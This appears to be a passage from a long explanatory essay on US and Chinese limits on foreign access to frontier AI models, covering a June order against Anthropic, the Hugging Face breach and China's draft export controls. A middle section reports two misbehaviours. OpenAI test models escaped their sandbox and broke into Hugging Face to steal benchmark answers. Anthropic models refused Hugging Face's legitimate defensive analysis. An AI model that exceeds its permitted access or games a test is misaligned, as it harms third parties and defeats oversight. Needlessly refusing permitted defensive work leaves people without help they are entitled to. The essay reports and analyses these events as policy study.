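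In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025 to show how dangerous the AI race could become, China steals the weights of the leading American company's model in early 2027, when the model is already speeding up that company's research. The theft narrows the American lead but does not put China ahead, largely because China has fewer chips, so even in this scenario stolen weights are not decisive by themselves.

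### What the strong claim's supporters think now

Bostrom has moved towards cooperation, proposing in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that foreigners be allowed to buy shares in the companies developing artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). The buyers could include rival governments, with a limit of perhaps 20% for any one country. A rival that shared in the profits and votes would have less reason to race or to resent the winner. The plan still leaves room for vetting staff against espionage, so rivals could own part of a company without being given its model weights.

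Nick Bostrom told Gulan Media in *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan* (2026) that he now thinks it more likely that AI will be roughly human-level for a period of at least several years. This makes complete surprise less likely, since governments have had time to notice what is coming. But that period is little guide to how fast AI will advance afterwards, and Bostrom still expects rapid developments.

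Aschenbrenner now runs an investment fund, also called Situational Awareness, which lost about $35 billion in July 2026. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes a New Yorker profile that credits him with several correct forecasts from 2024, including the scale of spending on AI infrastructure, Chinese spying on AI companies, and models that outperform people with PhDs at intellectual tasks. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach) finds his forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. His correct forecasts are a reason to take his views on the pace of AI seriously, but his claim about military dominance is untested because no country has yet had superintelligence while its rival lacked it.

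Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that he guessed there was a 50% chance of companies automating AI research by the end of 2028. In the testimony, which he published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he described a race between Anthropic and OpenAI and warned that the people in charge would come to depend on AI-written explanations to understand what their own companies were doing.

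Amodei has changed his advice more than his view of China. Early in 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, he wanted democracies to outpace autocracies while taking care to avoid catastrophe. By September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. He wanted democracies to slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If those projects got ahead, he wrote, they would be able to "militarily dominate democracies (for example with AI-driven drones)". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, discusses the sequel, which proposes a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves.

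Aschenbrenner also thinks a lead gives a country time for safety work. A country two years ahead could stop for six months to make a dangerous system safe, while a country two months ahead would be afraid to stop at all. A theft could therefore do great harm without putting China ahead, because it would push both countries to take more risks. This argument is easier to defend than the claim about domination because it requires only that governments fear losing the race, whether or not they are right about what the winner would get.

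In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) objects that Amodei asserts, but doesn't show, that a better model would lead to military domination. Bauschard points out that drones need minerals, factories, engineers and supply lines, and a country can lead in models while trailing in several of these. Aschenbrenner does try to explain this step with his robot factories, but they add another forecast to the argument.

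### Military-civil fusion

Most of the Chinese organisations that US agencies accuse of copying American models are private companies. Either claim holds only if what these companies gain reaches the Chinese state. Supporters of restriction point to military-civil fusion, the Chinese government's policy of making civilian companies and the armed forces share technology.

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* relies on two studies of procurement by the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, documented dozens of PLA contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology analysed nearly 3,000 AI-related PLA contracts and found that military-civil fusion creates systematic routes for technology to move from commercial laboratories to military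 and intelligence use. US officials have alleged that DeepSeek willingly supports China's military and intelligence operations.

Mahmood (2026), in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, a brief for the America First Policy Institute, argues that Chinese researchers have little choice but to cooperate with state intelligence work, because Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law requires citizens to do so. American companies work with their military too, but Anthropic was able to refuse the Pentagon certain uses of its models, although the government punished the company for refusing.

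The contracts are good evidence that the PLA wants commercial AI and gets it, but weaker evidence about military-civil fusion. The PLA could use DeepSeek's models without that policy because DeepSeek publishes their weights, and The Cipher Brief notes that the PLA already uses American open models. Fusion matters more for what a company keeps to itself, such as an unreleased model or its engineers' time. The contracts also don't show how well a system works or how much of its ability came from an American model.

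If the argument is right, a provider can't safely separate China's civilian customers from its military ones. That supports Anthropic's refusal to serve majority Chinese-owned businesses anywhere, a policy Chhabra (2025) described to the Senate on the company's behalf. The June order also covered citizens of US allies, and military-civil fusion alone can't justify that. The government would also need reason to think that models would leak to China through allied countries, a suspicion it had about SK Telecom.

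Mahmood applies the same reasoning to AI companies' staff. By one estimate, about 38% of the top AI researchers at American companies earned their first degree in China, and he concludes that unvetted foreign nationals are a "tremendous insider threat". In January 2026 a federal jury convicted a Chinese national, Linwei Ding, of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets from Google. But a Chinese degree does not establish a researcher's current nationality, and a law requiring people to spy does not show that most would. If American companies pushed these researchers out, they would lose much of the talent that gives them their lead, and some of it would go to Chinese competitors.

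### Whether a small chance is enough

Supporters of restriction often admit they don't know what China would do. Aschenbrenner writes that he doesn't know the Chinese leadership's intentions and that a China with superintelligence might behave responsibly, but he still thinks losing the race would "risk it all". Mahmood likewise writes that "we must assume" Chinese operatives will try to corrupt American models during training. Both think a government should act on even a small chance of an enormous, irreversible loss.

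As a rule for decisions, this says that a restriction is worthwhile if

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

where p₀ is the probability of the disaster without the restriction, p₁ the probability with it, L the size of the loss, and C everything the restriction costs. The probability may well be small, because the first five premises all have to be true. If each had an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, all five would hold about a third of the time. At 50% each, the figure falls to 3%. These percentages are only illustrations, but even 3% would justify a great deal of expense to avoid permanent domination by a dictatorship. Supporters are right that a government need not wait for proof.

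However, the left side of the formula depends on how much the restriction lowers the risk. Anthropic's tests suggested that China could already get the Amazon results from Kimi K2.7. If so, keeping those results from China achieved almost nothing, however severe a cyberattack might be. Preventing a further bypass that reached Mythos's own abilities might have achieved more.

The strong claim gives even less support to cutting off foreign customers. Aschenbrenner most fears the theft of a research model from inside a company, and turning away customers in Seoul or London would do little to prevent that. He mainly calls for much stronger security at AI companies. Chhabra called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

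The case for restriction becomes too broad if a small chance of disaster is enough to justify it, because every new frontier model might have a dangerous ability that nobody has found yet. Anthropic put Fable 5.2 on general sale in November 2026, and no one could prove that it was free of such risks. Limiting sales to Americans would not be enough, since resellers have run tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. Companies would have to keep their models off the market and eventually stop building them, because thieves can take unreleased models too. Harjas comes close to this conclusion, arguing that the United States should not let its companies advance the frontier until they can withstand attacks by foreign states.

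A government that restricts access because of a small chance of catastrophe also has to count the small chances of disaster that restriction creates. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics which warned that Chinese leaders who saw American companies nearing AGI might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the lead became permanent. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another. Just Security, which favours sanctions, acknowledges that China could retaliate by cutting off critical minerals.

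In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom shows how much the answer can change when a huge possible benefit is weighed against a huge possible loss. The loss he considered was AI itself killing everyone, not a rival state gaining power. If people can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence, but 1,400 if it succeeds and cures ageing, then building it raises average life expectancy unless the chance that everyone dies exceeds about 97%. Few people would accept such a gamble, but supporters of restriction rely on the same kind of arithmetic, with a huge loss in place of the huge benefit.

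Supporters of restrictions need a threshold to avoid restricting every model. Amodei proposes one in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Qualified outside testers would examine powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model only if it found an unacceptable risk in light of those tests. The proposal also includes protections against arbitrary or politically motivated decisions.

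## The case against broad limits on foreign access

Critics of the June order said it set a standard no model could meet, took tools away from defenders, gave customers and allies a reason to look for other suppliers, and locked foreign engineers out of their own company's product. Few of them oppose every limit on access. Anthropic, which lost the use of both models, wants the government to have the legal power to block dangerous models.

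### No model resists every jailbreak

Anthropic objected mainly to the standard of recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak. It expects people to find jailbreaks for every model, so it argued that this standard would force companies to stop releasing new models. Katie Moussouris, the security executive who had read Amazon's findings, doubted that the jailbreak should be fixed. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that she thought any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

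The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, compares jailbreaks to ordinary software flaws, which companies routinely patch without anyone declaring a national security crisis. It asks whether the government can now shut down an American model whenever somebody reports a flaw. The comparison is limited because a jailbreak can endanger people who have never used the model, while a flaw in an office program mostly endangers its users, who are safe once they install the patch. Patching a jailbreak also doesn't take back the answers an attacker already has. How much that matters depends on what the attacker could learn before the patch.

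A recall rule may also discourage companies from reporting problems. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, warned that AI companies might keep more models in-house and tell the government less about the models' weaknesses (Ma, 2026, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*). Anthropic had warned officials about Mythos and given them early access, and a report from one of its investors then led to the shutdown. The next company that finds a jailbreak in a partner's model has a reason to tell only the partner.

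Officials thought Mythos had abilities that other models lacked, and they never claimed that every jailbreak justified a recall. One told Politico that the government turned to the controls only "after begging them for hours" to cooperate. Their later conduct also counts against Anthropic's prediction, because they did not hold companies to a standard of perfection for long. They let Fable return on 1 July with a classifier that still misses some attempts, and companies have kept releasing stronger models since.

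The administration did not make clear what standard it would apply. In late June it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 until the company could offer assurances about its safeguards. This request partly answers R Street's complaint that only Anthropic faced controls, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) observed that not even the administration seemed to know what would satisfy it.

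### Defenders lose tools that attackers find elsewhere

Security specialists published an open letter against the order on 14 June, addressed to Commerce Secretary Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, organised it. SC Media counted 126 signatories, including at least 26 current or former chief security officers and 21 chief executives. By 16 June there were nearly 150 signatories. One was Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief responsible AI officer.

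The signatories argued that Amazon's technique only let Fable review code for security flaws, which they did not consider an offensive ability. They wrote that defenders need AI for this work because they have decades of old code to check and their adversaries are searching it too. They said Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones and thought the Chinese government probably had better unpublished models. In their view, the order took tools from defenders while attackers kept tools that were almost as good. The letter asked the government to restrict AI only "to the minimal extent necessary", based on scientific evidence and through a democratic process.

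Zack Korman, co-founder of the AI security startup Embroidery, replied that the letter's statements "contradict each other". They are in tension, because defenders would lose little by switching to GPT-5.5 for a few weeks unless Fable and Mythos were uniquely good at security work, in which case the government had some reason to keep those abilities from attackers. Korman pointed out that most defenders never had Mythos, because Anthropic offered it only to the members of Project Glasswing, about 200 by then. Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who opposed the order, criticised some signatories for playing down hacking abilities they had earlier presented as a threat. The letter is most convincing on code review, where Anthropic's comparison tests support it.

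A month later, Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets anyone can download, had a break-in. While under attack, it found that American models would not help it. The intruder turned out to be a group of OpenAI's models.

OpenAI (2026) explained that it was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. To measure their full ability, it had reduced the models' refusals and left its usual classifiers off. The test environment had no direct internet access, only a connection to an internal server for installing software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software and worked through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to get them. The attack ran from 9 to 13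 July.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) gives the victim's account of the intrusion, written before the company knew who was responsible. The intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on a machine that processes uploads. It collected credentials there and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the break-in, and the company then had to reconstruct the intruder's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events.

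Hugging Face's staff first sent this material, which included real attack commands and exploit code, to frontier models through commercial APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, the company later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the attacker's data or the credentials in it left the company's systems.

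David Sacks defended the order in June because Fable's guardrails had a hole in them, but he later complained that guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security". Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that Sacks saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform without trouble. His two positions are consistent only if a safeguard can tell defenders from attackers, and in this case it could not.

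The incident is better evidence against crude safeguards than against limits on foreign access. Hugging Face is an American company, and the filters that stopped it apply to customers everywhere. Anthropic's new classifier, a result of the June dispute, flags harmless coding requests more often, but Opus also refused the work, so the classifier can't be the whole explanation. The case also doesn't show that hostile hackers can find equally good tools elsewhere, because the attacker was a set of American models with their safeguards deliberately reduced, including a prototype that nobody outside OpenAI could use.

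However, hackers can download GLM-5.2, as Hugging Face did. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London argued in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) that restricting defenders while capable models remain available to attackers creates an "asymmetric disadvantage". He is right about any task that GLM-5.2 can do, but his argument does not extend to tasks that Mythos can do and GLM-5.2 cannot.

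Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, drew the broadest conclusion from the episode. He said all defenders need more powerful models without restrictions. His business is built on open models, and the company was more cautious in its own account. It wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

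Supporters of safeguards can reasonably propose giving vetted defenders fuller access. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, recommended that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do this instead of applying the same refusals to everybody. OpenAI already ran such a programme but admitted Hugging Face only after the break-in. Companies have to apply before they know they will need the help, and many small ones won't. A nationality rule would make this remedy harder to use because it would exclude even a carefully vetted bank in London.

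In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors, but notes that a ban on importing them would have deprived Hugging Face of the model that worked.

### Customers and allies look for other suppliers

R Street called the order "an effective advertisement" for countries to build their own AI or find other partners. Chinese developers are well placed to benefit because no government can switch off their open-weight models from abroad once a foreign company has downloaded them.

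Critics most often cite figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access hundreds of competing models. It measures use in tokens, the fragments of text that models process. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* reports that Chinese models averaged 11% of OpenRouter's traffic in 2025 and have exceeded 30% every week since 8 February 2026. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) reports that their share was more than 60% by August, while the American share had fallen from about 70% to 30% in a year. American firms were switching too, and in mid-July Chinese models handled 58% of the tokens those firms used on the platform.

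In the week to 22 November, Chinese models ranked first in usage on OpenRouter for the thirtieth week in a row. OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens that week. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that six of the nine most-used models were Chinese and together handled 111 trillion tokens, against 19 trillion for the three American ones.

That run began in early May, before Fable went on sale and more than a month before the order. Price explains it much better. An OpenRouter employee said Chinese open models were 60 to 90% cheaper, and the startup Lindy says it saves millions by moving all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) pointed out that most corporate work doesn't need the best model available.

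Token counts also exaggerate the shift. OpenRouter's figures exclude what customers buy directly from AI companies or through the large cloud platforms. Even on OpenRouter, open-weight models handled 78% of tokens in late November, but closed models, the kind OpenAI and Anthropic sell, still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Among the payments company Ramp's business customers that pay for AI, the share paying for platforms that offer open-source and Chinese models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July, while Anthropic and OpenAI remained dominant, Fortune (2026) reported.

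The usage figures show that Chinese suppliers are ready to take customers, but not that the order sent them any. A future order would most affect customers who pay high prices for difficult work, where American companies still do best. These customers would have the most trouble finding a substitute and the most reason to prepare one. After the order, Brian Hengesbaugh, a partner at the law firm Baker McKenzie, advised companies to plan for AI models becoming unavailable.

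Politicians in allied countries reacted quickly. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister running for president, said that a nation dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting. Neither was speaking for his government. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* collects these reactions.

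Official plans to depend less on American technology were already under way. The European Commission had proposed a package on "technological sovereignty" earlier in June, and Canada published a national AI strategy with similar aims in the same week as the order. These plans favour domestic suppliers and like-minded partners, and do not amount to embracing China. South Korea's science ministry even signed its memorandum with Anthropic while both models were offline. The order gave advocates of independence a vivid example, and a second or third order might do more damage.

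Amodei doesn't think winning foreign customers should be the main aim. He thinks AI may soon be the dominant source of military and economic power, not just another export. If he is right, keeping the strongest abilities from a rival matters more than losing some sales to DeepSeek. But his plan depends on allies. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips, chipmaking equipment and the benefits of AI, and to make membership attractive enough that other countries want to join. An order that puts the same limits on a British hospital as on a Chinese intelligence service makes joining less attractive.

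### American laboratories depend on foreign staff

The order barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from using the two models. R Street said that nobody can "geofence a foreign-born engineer sitting in your San Francisco office". "Foreign-born" is too broad, since the order applied to foreign nationals and many immigrants are US citizens. But people without US citizenship work throughout the industry, and a company that can't quickly separate their access from their colleagues' has to stop everyone's work or risk prosecution.

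Anthropic didn't say in its statement how many employees lost access. Mahmood cites a figure for top researchers with a first degree from China as evidence of an insider threat. That figure is only a rough guide to how international the workforce is.

Supporters of restriction are right that staff are a likely route for theft, but a rule about who may use a product addresses that threat poorly. Fable was on sale to the public, so an engineer at Anthropic gained little for a foreign government by using it. The danger lies in access to the weights and unpublished research methods, and a company can limit that access to people whose jobs require it, whatever their nationality. The engineers who lost access to Fable may also have included some that Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards.

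Customers face the difficulty too. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and the businesses that use their models to consider whether they now needed controls to check users' nationality. A multinational bank would have to check which of its programmers were foreign before letting them use a coding assistant. Murphy called the order "another step on the balkanization of technology", but noted that demands for proof of citizenship were becoming more common across new technologies.

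### No limits, or narrow limits set by law

Among the critics, Delangue comes closest to rejecting access limits altogether, at least for defenders. R Street considers export controls the wrong tool for a cloud service because it thinks they can work only where there are physical goods to track. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, would regulate the harm AI does in each sector and have independent testers assess the risks. The security executives' letter accepts restrictions if the evidence supports them.

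Amodei asked for considerably more government power than any of them. On 10 June, two days before the order, he proposed regulating frontier AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Until then, Anthropic had mainly supported laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures and test results. He now wanted mandatory outside testing of any company's model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A government agency or private organisations authorised and inspected by the government could run the tests. The government would be able to block a release or reverse one that had already happened.

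Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of seeking rules that would lock in its own dominance. Testing does cost a rich company a smaller share of its resources than a poor one. But two days later, a government order forced Anthropic itself to withdraw two models, and its response was consistent with its CEO's essay. The company repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, and objected that the order came without the transparent process and technical evidence it had called for.

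Unlike the June order, a ban under Amodei's proposal would apply to Americans as well as foreigners, because a model that fails a safety test is too dangerous for general release. The order would have left Fable on sale to any American, including one willing to pass its answers to a foreign government. Amodei does want to keep technology from China, but he proposes to do that by controlling chips and the machines that make them.

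The administration's best reply is that a foreign intelligence service could exploit a serious jailbreak within days, while a formal assessment might take weeks. A statute could allow for this by permitting a short emergency suspension that lapses unless independent testers confirm the danger. The government could still have taken Fable down on 12 June under such a law, but to keep it down it would soon have had to show that Amazon's technique unlocked abilities that other models lacked.

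## China's own fears and its export controls on AI models

Chinese leaders object to American limits on technology, and they are preparing limits of their own. At the opening of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping called on countries to oppose "overstretching the concept of national security" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others (Ng and Chan, 2026, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*). China had made this complaint long before the June order against Anthropic. When Xi repeated it, his commerce ministry was already discussing with Chinese companies how to restrict foreign access to their best models. In October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly on national security grounds.

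### What Beijing fears

Chinese officials worry about being attacked with American models. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, said that Mythos had alarmed Beijing by showing how much AI could strengthen cyberattacks, and that Chinese companies were trying to develop their own versions. In June, while Fable and Mythos were offline, the Chinese security company 360 called finding vulnerabilities with AI a new strategic capability and argued that China needed a system under its own control, according to Caijing's *360 Releases AI Security Report* (2026). The article is publicity for 360, which develops such systems. It credits the company's AI agent with finding 3,432 vulnerabilities, of which regulators had confirmed 105.

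China's export controls do little to address its fear that an American agency will attack it with Mythos, because the agency would need nothing from a Chinese laboratory. China's defence depends on finding and repairing flaws in its own software. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so a Chinese power company could not get the head start that Project Glasswing gave American firms. It would still benefit when those firms repaired software that it also used.

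The fear of losing Chinese technology fits the new controls better, as the case of Manus shows. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user), became famous in spring 2025 and moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore that summer. In December the American company Meta announced that it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks. On 27 April 2026 China blocked the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it, according to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026). In August Manus announced that it was independent again. Rong (2026) writes in *Nowhere to Run: China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, an article for the Chinese magazine South Reviews, that the case played an important part in bringing about the export controls.

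Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, complained that some countries restrict China's research while forcing it to hand over technology. He told the state newspaper Global Times (*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026) that regular updates to the export list would keep China's most advanced technologies from being "cherry-picked" by foreigners.

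Engineers can also take know-how abroad without selling a company or sending a file. Press reports in May 2026 described limits on foreign travel by Chinese AI researchers. Such limits can restrict the spread of knowledge that is hard to control with an export list, but they make it harder for researchers to work with colleagues abroad.

### The talks with Chinese companies

China's commerce ministry began closed-door talks with AI companies in June, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The state planning agency was also involved. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside the country.

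Reuters reported in July that the ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on both open and closed models, including unreleased ones. Nusca (2026), in *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models*, adds that officials considered treating the leak or theft of such technology as a national security offence and restricting who could invest in Chinese AI start-ups. Another July report, relayed in OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, cited two people involved in the discussions as saying the ministry was considering limits on foreigners downloading model weights and on sending important training data abroad. Foreign customers could still use the models as a service.

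Limits on downloads would have hurt Chinese developers, many of whom win foreign users by letting them download and adapt models. People in the industry warned regulators that tighter controls could slow innovation and adoption abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*.

The companies seem to have got much of what they wanted. The October draft offers nearly automatic permission for open releases. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, that officials had kept adjusting some of the AI thresholds since the first draft and had adopted many of the companies' suggestions. Yuyuan Tantian published their account in *What Is the "China AI Ban" About?* (2026).

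According to the same post, drafting began in the first half of 2026, so officials may have started before the American order of 12 June. The Manus investigation certainly came before it. The Chinese controls therefore do not appear to be simply retaliation for the order.

### What Announcement No. 48 would control

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, a proposal to add 40 technologies to China's export catalogue. Of these, 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine (Ministry of Commerce, 2026). The ministries would ban the export of 14 and restrict the export of the other 26.

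The catalogue covers technology, meaning know-how, designs and intellectual property. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. They can export any other technology freely if they register the contract, as Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* explains. The controls generally don't cover products made with a listed technology, so a company could sell a finished AI chip abroad while needing a licence to sell its design.

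China has used the catalogue to protect industries as well as national security. In July 2025 it added several technologies for making lithium-ion batteries, which CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* interprets as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in them. The solar technologies in the new draft fit the same pattern.

The main AI proposals are as follows.

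| Technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Large models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service | Prohibited |
| AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | Prohibited |
| High-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited |
| Large models trained on "important data" and then offered as a service | Restricted |
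| Core technology of large models that meet a test of size, training or ability | Restricted |
| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | Restricted |
| Other agents above set performance levels | Restricted |
| Advanced AI chip design and technology for very large computing clusters | Restricted |

Under Chinese data law, "core data" is a more sensitive category than "important data." A model trained on either would fall under the controls regardless of size.

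For other large models, Rong's account of the draft gives three tests, and meeting any one of them is enough:

- training took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), a figure that an American rule of January 2025 also used;
- the model has at least two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that include its weights;
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

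The tests can give different answers for the same model. Many large models activate only a small share of their parameters for each token. A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. Suppose a model has three trillion parameters but activates only 50 billion at a time, and its developer trains it on 30 trillion tokens. Its training takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the first threshold, but the model is still restricted because of its size. A much smaller model could fall below both numbers and be restricted because it performs unusually well.

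The ranking test is the hardest to apply. A model's rank changes whenever a competitor releases a better one, and leaderboards that measure different skills rank models differently. Yuyuan Tantian presents all three tests as clear, measurable standards that spare companies from guessing, but it also reports that companies now want more explicit guidance on how to apply the rules.

By Rong's count, Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed two trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the global top ten. The draft would have little effect on the versions of Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek that are already public. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so Baidu would need a licence to transfer the model's technology abroad.

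The limits on agents could affect ordinary commercial software. An agent would be restricted if, for example, it could do any of the following:

- break a task into at least 20 steps with 80% accuracy and complete 90% of the steps successfully;
- coordinate at least 60 agents at once, within set limits on time and consistency;
- choose among at least 200 outside tools with 90% accuracy, and succeed 90% of the time when combining three or more.

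Rong expects these tests to cover some office and productivity agents from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai if the companies transfer the technology abroad. A separate test for fast decision-making could apply to the systems behind AI players in strategy games, because the same methods have military uses.

The draft would control the design of processors made at 14 nanometres or smaller, among other criteria. Rong considers this a fairly low bar, which would cover the designs of China's main chip companies. The cluster rules would apply to systems of more than 10,000 AI chips, including the high-speed links between the chips and the methods that keep training going when some chips fail.

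#### Malicious code and vulnerability discovery

The ministry's main security argument is about software that writes malicious code and keeps changing it, which can help the code evade detection. A spokesperson said attackers could use this technology against critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems. According to Xinhua's *Commerce Ministry Explains Its Revision of the Export Catalogue* (Xie and Huang, 2026), the spokesperson warned of harm to China and to humanity's common security if non-state groups or other malicious actors acquired the technology. The spokesperson said the aim was to keep AI under human control.

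AI-assisted vulnerability discovery would need a licence but would not be banned. The lighter treatment makes sense because defenders need this ability too.

But finding flaws and writing malicious code are hard to separate in a general-purpose model. A model that programs well enough to find a flaw may also be able to write code that exploits it, and might write malware if its safeguards were removed. If officials treated every such model as prohibited technology, they would ban the export of many of China's best models and contradict their promise to keep most AI freely exportable. They presumably mean only specialised tools and methods, but a company planning to export a strong programming model would want written confirmation.

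### One model sent abroad in three ways

The ministry says that what matters is whether restricted technology moves from China to a foreign country. Suppose a German bank wants to use an unreleased model from a company in Hangzhou. The model was trained without core or important data, but it has 2.5 trillion parameters, so it is restricted under the size test.

When a company offers a model **as an API service**, the model stays on the company's servers in China. The draft doesn't count this as an export of the model's technology, so the company needs no licence. The same applies to websites, apps and other online software built on the model.

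If released with open weights, the model would qualify for automatic licensing, according to Caixin's *China Restricts or Bans Exports of 40 Technologies* (2026). The company would still have to file, but the ministry says it could then export the model almost at once. The controls exclude technology that is already public, so after the release the bank can download a copy and run it in Frankfurt without asking Beijing.

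If the company installs the unpublished weights on the bank's own machines, this local deployment is a technology export and needs an ordinary licence, which officials could refuse. If the company instead ran the model for the bank in its own cloud in Germany, the weights would still leave China, but the ministry considers that risk easier to control and would allow automatic licensing. The rules would not cover putting a small, reduced version on the bank's phones.

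The rules are therefore stricter about giving a single foreign customer a private copy than about releasing a model to the whole world. A rival can download a public model too, so the rules seem poorly suited to keeping an ability from it. They make more sense if the aim is to stop Chinese companies from quietly selling their best unpublished technology while Chinese models keep spreading abroad.

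The spokesperson said the exemption for API services applies to restricted models and didn't extend it to prohibited ones, so a company that wanted to sell foreigners online access to a malware generator could not safely rely on it.

### Registration and the first two companies

The thresholds are still proposals, but since 16 October companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any technology on the draft list. This requirement lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) notes that it also covers exports already under way.

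A company must register if it transfers ownership of the technology abroad or licenses it for use there. It must also register if the owner or actual controller of technology in China becomes a foreign entity. This second condition closely matches the Manus case. The ministry can add other situations by notice. The company reports the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price.

Announcement No. 48 requires companies to register before exporting but includes no instruction to wait for approval. The Commerce Ministry says it wants this information to understand demand, manage exports better and guard against risks, according to CCTV News's *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on the Export Catalogue* (2026).

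On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, translated the post as saying that they had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", and other English reports described an approval. The Chinese post says only that the two companies completed the registration formalities and then completed their open-source release and licensing for use abroad, which describes a filing more than a decision by officials to grant a right.

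Foreigners could already use both companies' models before the announcement, as ChinaTechNews pointed out in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The post does not identify the models or the foreign recipients, and neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions. Both registrations took less than a week, which is some evidence that the new procedure can be quick, but little evidence of how officials would treat a harder case, such as the sale of an unpublished model to an American company.

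The comment period closed on 15 November. The ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue by early December, so companies still have to register while the bans and licence requirements are still in draft.

### How far China's fear mirrors the American one

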